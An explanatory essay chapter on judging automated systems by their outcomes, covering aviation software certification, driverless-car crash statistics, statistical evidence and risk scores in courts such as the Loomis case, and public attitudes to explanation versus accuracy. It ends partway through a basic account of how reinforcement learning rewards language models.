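The standard's checks reduce the chance that a program is flawed, and testing limits how often a flawed one would fail. Suppose there is at most one chance in 10,000 that a program is flawed, and tests show that a flawed one would fail at most once in 1,000 uses. The chance of failure is then at most one in 10 million. Rushby thinks figures like these may be realistic for Level A software. That would be very good, but still a hundred times worse than one in a billion.

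But the chance that a program is flawed is a judgment, and nobody has measured how much each check reduces it. In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) argue that there is a large gap between following a good process and achieving a low failure rate. They quote the software safety researcher John McDermid, who found that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter levels produce software that fails less often. Habli and colleagues want companies to explain how their evidence supports the safety of the particular product.

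A program can also meet its requirements perfectly when the requirements are wrong. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw with software that followed a rule much like the spoiler rule above. One set of wheels touched down well before the other, so the spoilers and reverse thrust came on late. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Rushby concluded in 2011 that essentially all known failures of flight software came from bad requirements, and none from programming errors.

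The Boeing 737 MAX is the worst example. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was pointing up too steeply. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor made the software push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Daniels and Tudor point out that the software did what its requirements specified. Boeing's safety assessment had rated such a failure as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. Checking the software against its requirements could not have revealed that this assumption was wrong.

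One alternative to a standard is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It makes a company explain why its evidence shows that the system is safe, but the explanation can be poor. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Rushby notes that an independent review found the aircraft's safety case worthless. The review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and left many hazards unresolved.

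The best defence of DO-178B and DO-178C is the service record. In 2021 there were 27,012 commercial jets in service, and according to Daniels and Tudor, no passenger flight had ended in the loss of the aircraft because software developed to either standard failed to meet its requirements. That claim excludes the 737 MAX crashes, where the requirements themselves were wrong. The record also can't confirm a rate of one failure per billion hours for any one program. Even if all 27,012 jets ran the same program and each flew 3,000 hours a year, collecting the three billion hours needed would take 37 years.

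Rushby suggests that the record is also good because aircraft designs change slowly, investigators look into every accident, and a few experienced companies do most of the work. The record is therefore better evidence for the whole certification system than for DO-178C alone. Software has also made flying safer. Half of all aviation deaths once happened when disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground, and computerised warnings have largely ended such accidents.

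### Machine learning in aircraft

In test flights that finished in 2020, Airbus landed an airliner using cameras and image recognition instead of radio beams. This method is closer to how a pilot lands but much harder to certify. An image-recognition network is a fairly short program that multiplies and adds a long list of numbers learned from examples. Processing a single picture can run almost every statement in the program, so the network could pass a code coverage test without recognising a runway. Engineers also can't write down exactly what every runway looks like, so they rely on training pictures to define the task.

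EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, accepts that the behaviour of a machine-learning model can't be separated from its data and training. It wants developers to state the conditions in which the system will work, show how they chose and labelled the data, and test the system on new and unusual cases. Developers must also monitor the system after approval. Earlier EASA guidance called the data and training requirements *learning assurance*, which extends process assurance beyond the code to the data and training.

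EASA's roadmap divides aviation AI into four levels. Level 0 covers programs that analyse information without contributing to a decision. At Level 1, AI helps a person, and at Level 2 it can act under human supervision. Level 3 allows automated operation with little or no human intervention.

The detailed rules are unfinished. EASA published its first formal proposal in November 2025 and proposed new guidance in June 2026. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are also writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft (ARP6983 in America, ED-324 in Europe). In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) hoped to publish it by June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December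 2026.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours starting with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes AI that stops learning before approval from AI that keeps learning in service. The second kind is harder to certify because it may no longer be the system that engineers tested. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently.

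Good data and careful training don't remove the need to count failures. If a network recognises the runway in a million independent test pictures without an error, the rule of three supports an error rate of no more than three in a million. An aircraft can check several pictures before acting, but fog or glare could spoil all of them, so the errors may not be independent.

One way around this is to monitor the network with a simple conventional program. If the network commands too fast a descent, for example, the monitor can disconnect it and alert the pilot. Rushby recommends such monitors for complex software in general, because they are simple enough to check thoroughly. But a monitor can catch only the dangers its designers thought of, and the aircraft still needs a safe way to keep flying once the monitor disconnects the network.

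### How many miles would prove a driverless car safe?

Road crashes are common enough to give driverless cars a useful record, but deaths are rare. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as people. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

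Measuring the death rate accurately would take much more driving. To estimate it to within 20% with 95% confidence, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. The human rate also changes, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022. At that rate, the 275 million miles would fall to 224 million.

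Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Those miles included fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo's software was hardly to blame, but the statistics for human drivers also include deaths that a driver did nothing to cause. Counting one such death would raise the distance required from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone, so it reports them together with serious injuries.

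Its figures for injuries are much stronger. The table compares the number of crashes involving Waymo's cars, whoever was at fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from the differences Waymo published. The intervals are approximate and don't include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
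|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. Waymo avoided the most injury crashes at intersections, where its cars had 15 compared with an expected 404. Its percentage reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169.

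### Are the comparisons fair?

Waymo's human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for deciding whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries, but it doesn't show that the software drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says it can't reliably compare its software with sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

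Newer cars are also safer, whoever drives them. A study with the insurer Swiss Re allowed for this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those of people driving recent models. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers overall, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

The record may not hold in other conditions. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), Waymo drives on urban roads it has already mapped. The company's comparison also leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Like the mammography software in Norway, Waymo's software changes over time, and the total combines miles driven by different versions.

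An independent study supports the main result but finds a smaller difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, looked at about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% lower overall, very close to Waymo's own figure.

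The smaller overall reduction partly reflects which crashes the researchers counted. People fail to report about half of their crashes, while companies have to report even minor ones, so the researchers had to judge which of the companies' crashes a person would have reported. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. It covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the federal regulator, and its results are in the same direction as Waymo's, but its method can't show how often any company's cars crash.

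### What regulators ask for besides crash rates

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had published figures showing that its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers, but the figures did not show whether the cars could recognise a person trapped underneath.

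Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone yet. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses stopped for children. A competent driver knows to stop for a school bus even if no child is visible. The cars could break this rule many times before hitting a child, and until then the crash rate would not rise.

International rules therefore govern both the car's behaviour and the manufacturer's practices. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane. The system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and the rules use a competent and careful human driver as a guide to what is preventable. Authorities also review the manufacturer's safety management, and the car must record when the system was driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024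 likewise compares the system with a careful and competent driver, a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's statistics.

In January 2026, a working group approved the draft of a broader UN regulation on automated driving. It requires a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and roads, and reports on how the cars perform once they are in use. Waymo also uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and treats its crash statistics as a later check on that decision. The safety case comes first because a company can't collect hundreds of millions of driverless miles without putting the cars on public roads.

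Regulators then need enough information to do the later check themselves. American companies have to report crashes to the federal regulator, but they don't have to report how far their cars have driven. IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage, so outsiders couldn't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

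## Courts and public agencies, where accuracy may not be enough

If every company published its driverless mileage, anyone could work out whose cars crash least, and for most purposes that would be enough to decide which cars to allow. Courts sometimes refuse to decide a case on figures that are just as good, and the simplest examples involve no machine. Courts are therefore the natural place to test the fourth premise of the equal-results argument, that nobody has a claim to anything beyond the right result.

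### Gatecrashers and buses

Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 100 bought tickets and the other 900 climbed the fence. The organisers have no record of who paid, so they pick a spectator at random and sue him for the price of a ticket. There is a 90% chance that he owes it, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet most people feel that he shouldn't have to pay. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made this kind of case famous in 1977. *Statistical evidence and individual litigants* compares it with a case in which the risk of error is also one in ten but a verdict against the defendant seems fine.

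In 1945 the highest court of Massachusetts rejected a claim by a woman who said that a bus had forced her to swerve into a parked car. The company she sued ran the only licensed bus service on that street, but the court did not think this was enough to prove that the bus was the company's. *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* sets out a version of the case in which a bus hits a pedestrian on a route with 100 buses, 80 run by the Blue company and 20 by the Red company. The only witness can't tell whose bus it was. Most people think the Blue company should not be liable, although there is an 80% chance that its bus was responsible. But Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) observe in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* that the law readily accepts an eyewitness who is only about 70% reliable.

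Courts that trust witnesses and ignore statistics can reach the less likely answer. Suppose there are 100 such accidents, 80 of them caused by Blue buses, and a witness who is right 70% of the time sees them all. She correctly reports a Red bus in 14 of the 20 Red accidents and wrongly reports one in 24 of the 80 Blue accidents. She therefore reports a Red bus 38 times, and in 24 of those cases, or 63%, the bus was Blue. A court that heard only from her would find against the Red company.

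### What a statistic might lack

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Thomson argued that statistics lack a causal connection to the fact in dispute. In her example, a weaving taxi makes Mrs Smith swerve and crash, and six in ten of the town's taxis belong to Red Cab. If a witness saw a red taxi, its colour caused her to believe it was red, so a correct verdict that relied on the witness would be no accident. Red Cab's share would have been six in ten whichever taxi was weaving, so a correct verdict that relied on that share would be partly luck.

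The rodeo case is a problem for this account. Each person who climbed the fence helped cause the gap between 1,000 spectators and 100 tickets. If the defendant was one of them, he helped cause the statistic that the organisers are using against him, but the lawsuit seems no fairer for it. Thomson could say that this is the wrong kind of causal connection. She would then have to explain what the right kind is without simply listing the evidence people find acceptable.

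Enoch and colleagues propose *sensitivity* instead. A finding is sensitive if the court would not have made it had the facts been different. If the bus had been Red, the witness would probably have said so, and the court would not have blamed the Blue company. But the Blue company would still have run 80 of the 100 buses, so a court that relied on that figure would have blamed it anyway.

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) objects that, on both accounts, a court is always at fault when it convicts an innocent person. Suppose a court convicts a stranger because a careful, honest witness mistook him for a thief. His guilt can't have caused her belief, because he isn't guilty, and the court convicted him even though he hadn't done it. Both accounts therefore imply that the evidence was of the wrong kind, yet the court may have done everything it should.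 Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, reply that their account, once clarified, can handle such counterexamples.

They also doubt that courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* calls it "knowledge-fetishism" to tolerate more wrong verdicts so that the right ones count as knowledge. In *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, Enoch and Fisher argue that incentives give courts a better reason to care. If courts accepted the 90% figure, a spectator who had bought a ticket would be as likely to lose in court as one who hadn't, so he would have less reason to buy one. In the bus case, the Blue company would pay for all 100 accidents and the Red company for none, so the Red company would have little reason to drive carefully.

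This is a good reason for courts to be wary of such statistics. It counts against the first premise, that the measure captures everything that matters, because the share of correct verdicts leaves out the effects of verdicts on future behaviour. It doesn't show that the fourth premise is false.

A few writers think the intuition is a mistake. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics can be enough for a conviction or a finding of liability, and gives a psychological explanation for why people feel otherwise. Ross, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, calls defending liability in the bus case "heretical" among philosophers today. But if courts refuse to rely on the statistics and always find for the Blue company, they reach the wrong result in 80 cases out of 100 instead of 20, and 80 injured pedestrians get nothing from the company that hit them. In experiments that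 the psychologist Gary Wells published in 1992, people put the chance that a Blue bus was responsible at about 80% whether the evidence came from a witness or from traffic figures, but they were much more willing to find against the company on the witness's evidence.

Courts have not been consistent either. A Michigan appeals court allowed a claim against Hertz over a yellow truck with its logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. In 1980 California's Supreme Court went further in a case about DES, a pregnancy drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it. The daughters couldn't tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its market share. *The Blue Bus Paradox is not about Statistics* (2026) defends treating the DES case differently from the bus case, because the DES shares reflect a stable causal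 mechanism and the bus shares reflect only which routes each company happens to run. That distinction is hard to maintain, since a company that runs most of the buses seems to cause most of the accidents for an equally stable reason. The better argument for the DES ruling is that each manufacturer pays for roughly the harm it did, which also solves the incentive problem.

### The secret score in *State v. Loomis*

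Like the rodeo figure, a score that predicts crime describes a group. It estimates how often people who resemble the defendant reoffend, and it would often be the same even if the defendant were about to change his ways.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a program that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing a person's criminal file and interview answers with data on other offenders. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine whether an offender went to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with Loomis's record and the seriousness of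 the crime, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the program's formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy, that the judge had sentenced him based on data about a group, and that the program used his sex as a factor.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) reviews the evidence on accuracy, which was mixed. New York had found COMPAS satisfactory. Researchers who evaluated it for California's prisons in 2007 could not recommend it, but a 2010 study found that its general scale reached 0.70, the conventional standard, while its violence scale did not. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that black defendants in one Florida county were far more likely than white ones to be wrongly rated as higher risk,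 which Northpointe disputed. Nobody had validated the program on people in Wisconsin. The judges added that they were in no position to assess the science.

They upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores in future cases. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely remain in the community. Judges must also explain what other factors support the sentence. Each report must carry a written warning that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies have raised concerns about race, that Wisconsin has not validated the program, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

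On secrecy, the judges reasoned that Loomis could at least check the 21 answers about his criminal history that came with the report. He could have corrected a wrong number of arrests, but he couldn't see how much each arrest counted. A bank that refused him a credit card would have had to give him its main reasons. On sex, the judges accepted that men reoffend more often than women and that a program ignoring this would misjudge both, so accuracy was enough to justify taking sex into account. But Loomis had not claimed a breach of equal protection, the constitutional rule that most directly covers treating men and women differently.

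The limits did not change Loomis's sentence. The trial judge had told him that he was "identified, through the COMPAS assessment" as a high risk, but later said that the sentence would have been the same without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The warnings are also hard to use, because a judge who knows that some studies have raised concerns about race still can't tell whether a particular defendant's score of eight should be a six.

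### Strangers who did as well as COMPAS

The equal-results argument depends on the machine being at least as good as people. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS was better than people with no training. They recruited 400 people online, gave each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Florida, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the pooled answers were right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65.2%. The participants had seven facts about each defendant, while COMPAS had up to 137. Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

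In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected that the experiment had overstated how well people predict reoffending. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, but judges seldom get such feedback. About half the defendants had been arrested again, so guessing that half would reoffend worked well. The researchers repeated the experiment and added other sets of cases. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the two sets that used COMPAS.

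| Prediction | People, not told results | People, told results | COMPAS | Researchers' formula | Assuming nobody reoffends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| Arrest for a violent crime (11%) | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

For violent crime, participants without feedback made about 400 mistakes per 1,000 defendants and COMPAS made about 110. Most of the participants' mistakes were overestimates of the danger, even though the researchers had told them how rare violent rearrest was. But predicting that no one would be rearrested for a violent crime would have been as accurate as COMPAS, so its 89% accuracy is little evidence that it can identify dangerous defendants. A fairer test is whether the people rated riskiest reoffend more. In another set of cases, 9% of people returned to prison. The half that participants rated riskiest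 included 58% of those who returned, while the half rated riskiest by LSI-R, a checklist that many prisons use, included 74%.

Lin and colleagues make a good case that statistical tools can beat untrained people under realistic conditions, though they did not test judges. Their findings don't support secrecy, because their own formula used the facts they gave participants and did at least as well as COMPAS. A court could therefore have had an equally good score with every weight disclosed. In *Loomis*, the defendant could not examine the formula, and keeping it secret brought the court no known gain in accuracy.

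### Teachers who could not check their ratings

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. The program estimated how much a teacher had added to pupils' test scores by comparing those scores with the ones predicted from the pupils' earlier results. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective. The teachers' union and several teachers sued.

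SAS kept its source code secret even from the district. The teachers' expert had limited access to the system and could not reproduce the ratings. Mistakes in a teacher's data were also hard to correct, because the program calculated all the ratings together and changing one could change the others. The district therefore would not promptly recalculate a rating, even if it was wrong.

In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith ruled that a jury could find that the district had violated the teachers' right to due process. Under the Constitution, public employees with secure posts cannot lose them without a fair procedure, and Smith thought a teacher could not meaningfully contest a rating that nobody outside SAS could verify. But he threw out the claim that the ratings were too inaccurate to use at all, because the law lets governments use blunt methods if there is some rational basis for them. The district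 settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such ratings while they remained unverifiable.

Smith did not order SAS to publish its code. He thought the company could keep it secret, but that the district then could not use the program to fire teachers. *Loomis* allowed a secret score with a warning attached, and such a warning helps a judge who has other evidence to weigh. In Houston the rating could be the main reason a teacher lost a job, so a warning would have helped much less.

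### England's exam grades

In 2020 the pandemic forced England to cancel its school exams, including the A-levels that decide university places. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. Teachers' estimates tend to be generous, so Ofqual used a program to keep the national results close to those of earlier years.

For large classes, the program ignored the estimated grades and used only the ranking. Suppose one in ten of a school's chemistry students had received an A over the previous three years and none had received the top grade, an A*. In a class of 20, the two highest-ranked students would get an A and nobody would get an A*. Ofqual adjusted these proportions if the class had done unusually well or badly in earlier exams, but a brilliant student at a weak school could still be unable to get the top grades.

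Ofqual published the results on 13 August, and about 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers had estimated. The method also favoured small classes, because it gave them some or all of their teachers' estimates, and private schools have more small classes. Students protested outside the education department. On 17 August the government replaced the calculated grades with teachers' estimates, except where the calculated grade was higher. About 38% of A-levels were then graded A or A*, up from about 25% in 2019.

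When Ofqual tested its method on the 2019 exams, the calculated grade was usually within one grade of the real result but often not exactly right. There were no exams in 2020, so nobody could measure the accuracy of either the calculated grades or the teachers' estimates. Ofqual cared most about keeping the national pattern of grades stable, and the calculated grades did this much better than the teachers' estimates, leaving the pattern almost unchanged. But students applied to university with their individual grades. Many felt that the government had marked them on the record of strangers who had attended their school, a complaint much like the rodeo spectator's. They couldn't appeal against their teachers' ranking, and a school could contest the calculation only on narrow grounds.

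Many students also believed that their grades were wrong, so the withdrawal does not prove that they were owed something beyond accuracy. But a student might still object to a perfect forecast of her grade, because an A-level is supposed to be earned and she never had a chance to sit the exam.

### Why courts accept breath tests

Courts have convicted drivers on a machine's reading for decades. A breath-testing device measures the alcohol in a driver's breath, often by how much infrared light the alcohol absorbs, and multiplies the result by about 2,100 to estimate the alcohol in the blood. Few drivers or judges could explain how the device works, and the true ratio of blood alcohol to breath alcohol varies from person to person. Many American states avoid arguments about the ratio by making it an offence to drive with a certain amount of alcohol in the breath.

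In 2008 New Jersey's Supreme Court had to decide whether to trust the Alcotest, a breath-testing device that combined an infrared sensor with a fuel cell that measured alcohol chemically. Before ruling, the court had independent experts examine the source code, and they found an error that could affect the result when a driver gave a third sample. The court accepted the device on condition that the manufacturer fix the error, the police recalibrate each device every six months, and prosecutors give defendants the calibration records. A valid result also required two breath samples that closely agreed.

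The same court enforced these conditions in 2018, when it threw out the results of more than 20,000 tests after finding that a police sergeant had skipped a thermometer check while calibrating the devices. Most of the readings were probably right, but the state had to show that the devices had been working properly and could no longer do so.

A breath device differs from COMPAS mainly in how easily somebody can check its answer. A technician can test the device on a solution with a known amount of alcohol, and a driver can often get a blood test. The reading is also sensitive in Enoch's sense, since the device would have shown a different number if the driver had stayed sober. But nobody can check a single COMPAS prediction that a man is a high risk. If he goes to prison and commits no crime there, the score may have been wrong, or prison may have stopped him.

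### The federal rule that stalled

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires the side calling an expert witness to show that her methods are reliable, including any AI she relies on. This leaves a gap when nobody calls an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who notes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

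The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close the gap. The August 2025 draft applied the tests for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert witness. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, even though the draft exempted "simple scientific instruments". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group, argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence by giving parties a way to present it. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted a rule because it thought prosecutors were already using AI evidence without experts.

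In May 2026 the committee declined to recommend the rule and redrafted it. The new text, printed in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), covers only AI. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It also requires notice to the other side.

Under the draft note to judges, a court should usually find that an AI system nobody can explain has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering it can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained it and by producing evidence such as validation studies with a low error rate. Judges should also ask whether those studies resemble the case at hand, whether independent people have evaluated the system, and whether the opponent has learned enough about how it works. These questions closely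 match the premises of the equal-results argument. The committee still worried that nobody can cross-examine a machine, and suggested telling jurors not to assume that a result is reliable because a machine produced it.

None of this is law. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for at least three years. In June, the committee that oversees the drafters sent the rule back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium the drafters scheduled for October on whether they needed the rule at all. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if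 the rule is adopted, it would not apply to a case like *Loomis*, because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing.

### What people want from a decision

The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 about their dealings with police and courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that whether people saw the authorities as legitimate depended more on how fairly they thought officials had treated them than on whether they got what they wanted. They cared about being able to tell their side and about whether officials were neutral, courteous and acting in good faith. Those who saw the law as legitimate also said they broke it less.

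These were people's own accounts, and someone who already trusts the police may remember an officer as fair. Experiments have given mixed results. Police in Queensland ran 60 roadside breath-testing operations. At a randomly chosen half, officers used a script to explain the test, invite questions and thank the driver. Drivers at those stops rated the police more highly, though only about one in eight returned the questionnaire. When researchers tried something similar in Scotland, drivers' trust and satisfaction fell, possibly because the officers resented having to follow the script. So a procedure that is better on paper may not make people feel better treated.

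In 2019 van der Veer and colleagues asked two citizens' juries in England, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, to weigh accuracy against explanation in AI. Each jury had 18 members, who heard from experts over five days and considered four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys for transplant, choosing candidates for a job, and deciding which offenders should get a rehabilitation programme. They compared a fully explainable system that was right 75% of the time, a partly explainable one at 85% and an opaque one at 95%. The researchers reported in 2021 that jurors generally preferred accuracy in the two medical cases. In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors gave explanation at least as much weight as accuracy, because they wanted applicants and offenders to be able to challenge decisions and learn from them.

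Thirty-six jurors can't represent a country, but they had far longer to think than someone answering a survey. Nussberger and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies in which 2,475 participants rated many possible uses of AI. People valued explanations for almost every use, and more so when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to give up accuracy to get an explanation, they put accuracy first, most strongly in high-stakes cases. In both the juries and the experiments, then, people were willing to give up explanations for accuracy in medicine. The results are harder to reconcile on criminal justice, where the jurors had heard arguments about the right to challenge a decision.

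The wording of the question matters too. In a 2023 survey of about 4,000 British adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, only about one in ten put accuracy ahead of explanation as a general rule, but the question included no figures and no patient who might die. When the two institutes repeated the survey for a 2025 report, about two-thirds of respondents said that being able to appeal AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI, slightly more than chose information about how the decisions were made.

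Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave Americans descriptions of court cases about a consumer refund, bail and a criminal sentence. They varied whether the judge was a person or an AI, whether there was a hearing, and whether the reasoning was understandable. Participants thought AI judges were less fair than human ones, but an AI judge that held a hearing and gave understandable reasons seemed about as fair to them as a human judge who did neither. Part of the gap between human and AI judges came from participants' belief that the human judge would be more accurate. Some people who appear to reject a machine on principle may therefore only doubt its accuracy.

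In all these studies, participants are either told how accurate the system is or left to guess. When they prefer accuracy to explanation, they are choosing accuracy that someone else has already proved. Real defendants and job applicants have no such guarantee, and an explanation is one of the few ways they could notice a mistake.

### Acceptance and legitimacy

This research shows whether people accept decisions, which depends on what they know and how officials present the decisions. It cannot show that a decision is legitimate, because process legitimacy depends on whether the institution used permitted grounds and steps. A court that convicted people without hearing them would lack process legitimacy even if it were popular, and a properly made ruling may be widely hated.

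In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task with a target. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some gave it afterwards, when it could change nothing, and some had no say. Those who spoke before the decision thought it fairest, but those who spoke too late to affect it still thought it fairer than did those who had not spoken at all.

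An agency could exploit this by giving people a courteous hearing, a page of reasons and a form for comments, and then following a bad score as before. The procedure would make people less likely to complain, so the errors would last longer. The warnings in *Loomis* carry some of this risk, because they let a judge who relies on a doubtful score describe the sentence as properly considered.

Even a sincere procedure can lead to worse decisions. A judge who hears a defendant, weighs everything and explains the sentence may still predict violence much less accurately than a formula. If courts reject a more accurate formula because it doesn't follow such a procedure, some people will stay in prison who would have done no harm, and others will be attacked by someone the formula would have flagged as dangerous. These people have claims too, and knowing that the judge followed the proper steps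 would not comfort them.

The case for a procedure therefore depends on its purpose, and one way to identify that purpose is to ask whether people would still complain if everyone knew the answer was right. In Houston, the complaint would mostly disappear. The teachers wanted to check their ratings because the ratings might be wrong, and a school district could meet that concern with a better program and an independent audit. Similarly, a driver who knows that his breath reading is correct loses little if he never sees the calibration records. These safeguards are meant to ensure accuracy, so officials can judge them by whether they catch errors.

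The complaint is harder to answer when a decision blames somebody. A conviction is meant to be a response to what a person did, so even a guilty defendant is owed a chance to reply. A sentence is partly a punishment for the crime and partly a forecast of whether the person will commit another. The Wisconsin Supreme Court recognized this when it barred judges from using risk scores to set the length of a sentence, because a person's chance of committing another crime doesn't measure how much punishment he deserves for the last one, and this would still be true if the scores were perfectly accurate.

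## What training on results teaches an AI

Engineers wrote every rule in an airliner's autopilot, and lenders could read every point on a scorecard. The developers of language models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude specify far less of how their systems work. For a large part of the training, they decide only which results earn a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to get those results more often. In effect, they rely on the equal-results argument while they build the model, before any institution has to decide whether to accept the model.

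### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, picking each at random according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. *Reinforcement learning* changes those probabilities by rewarding some results. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a common method has four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions, say eight, which differ because of the random picks.
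2. A program looks only at the final answers and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. The algorithm makes every piece of text in the right solutions slightly more likely in similar contexts, and every piece in the wrong ones slightly less likely.

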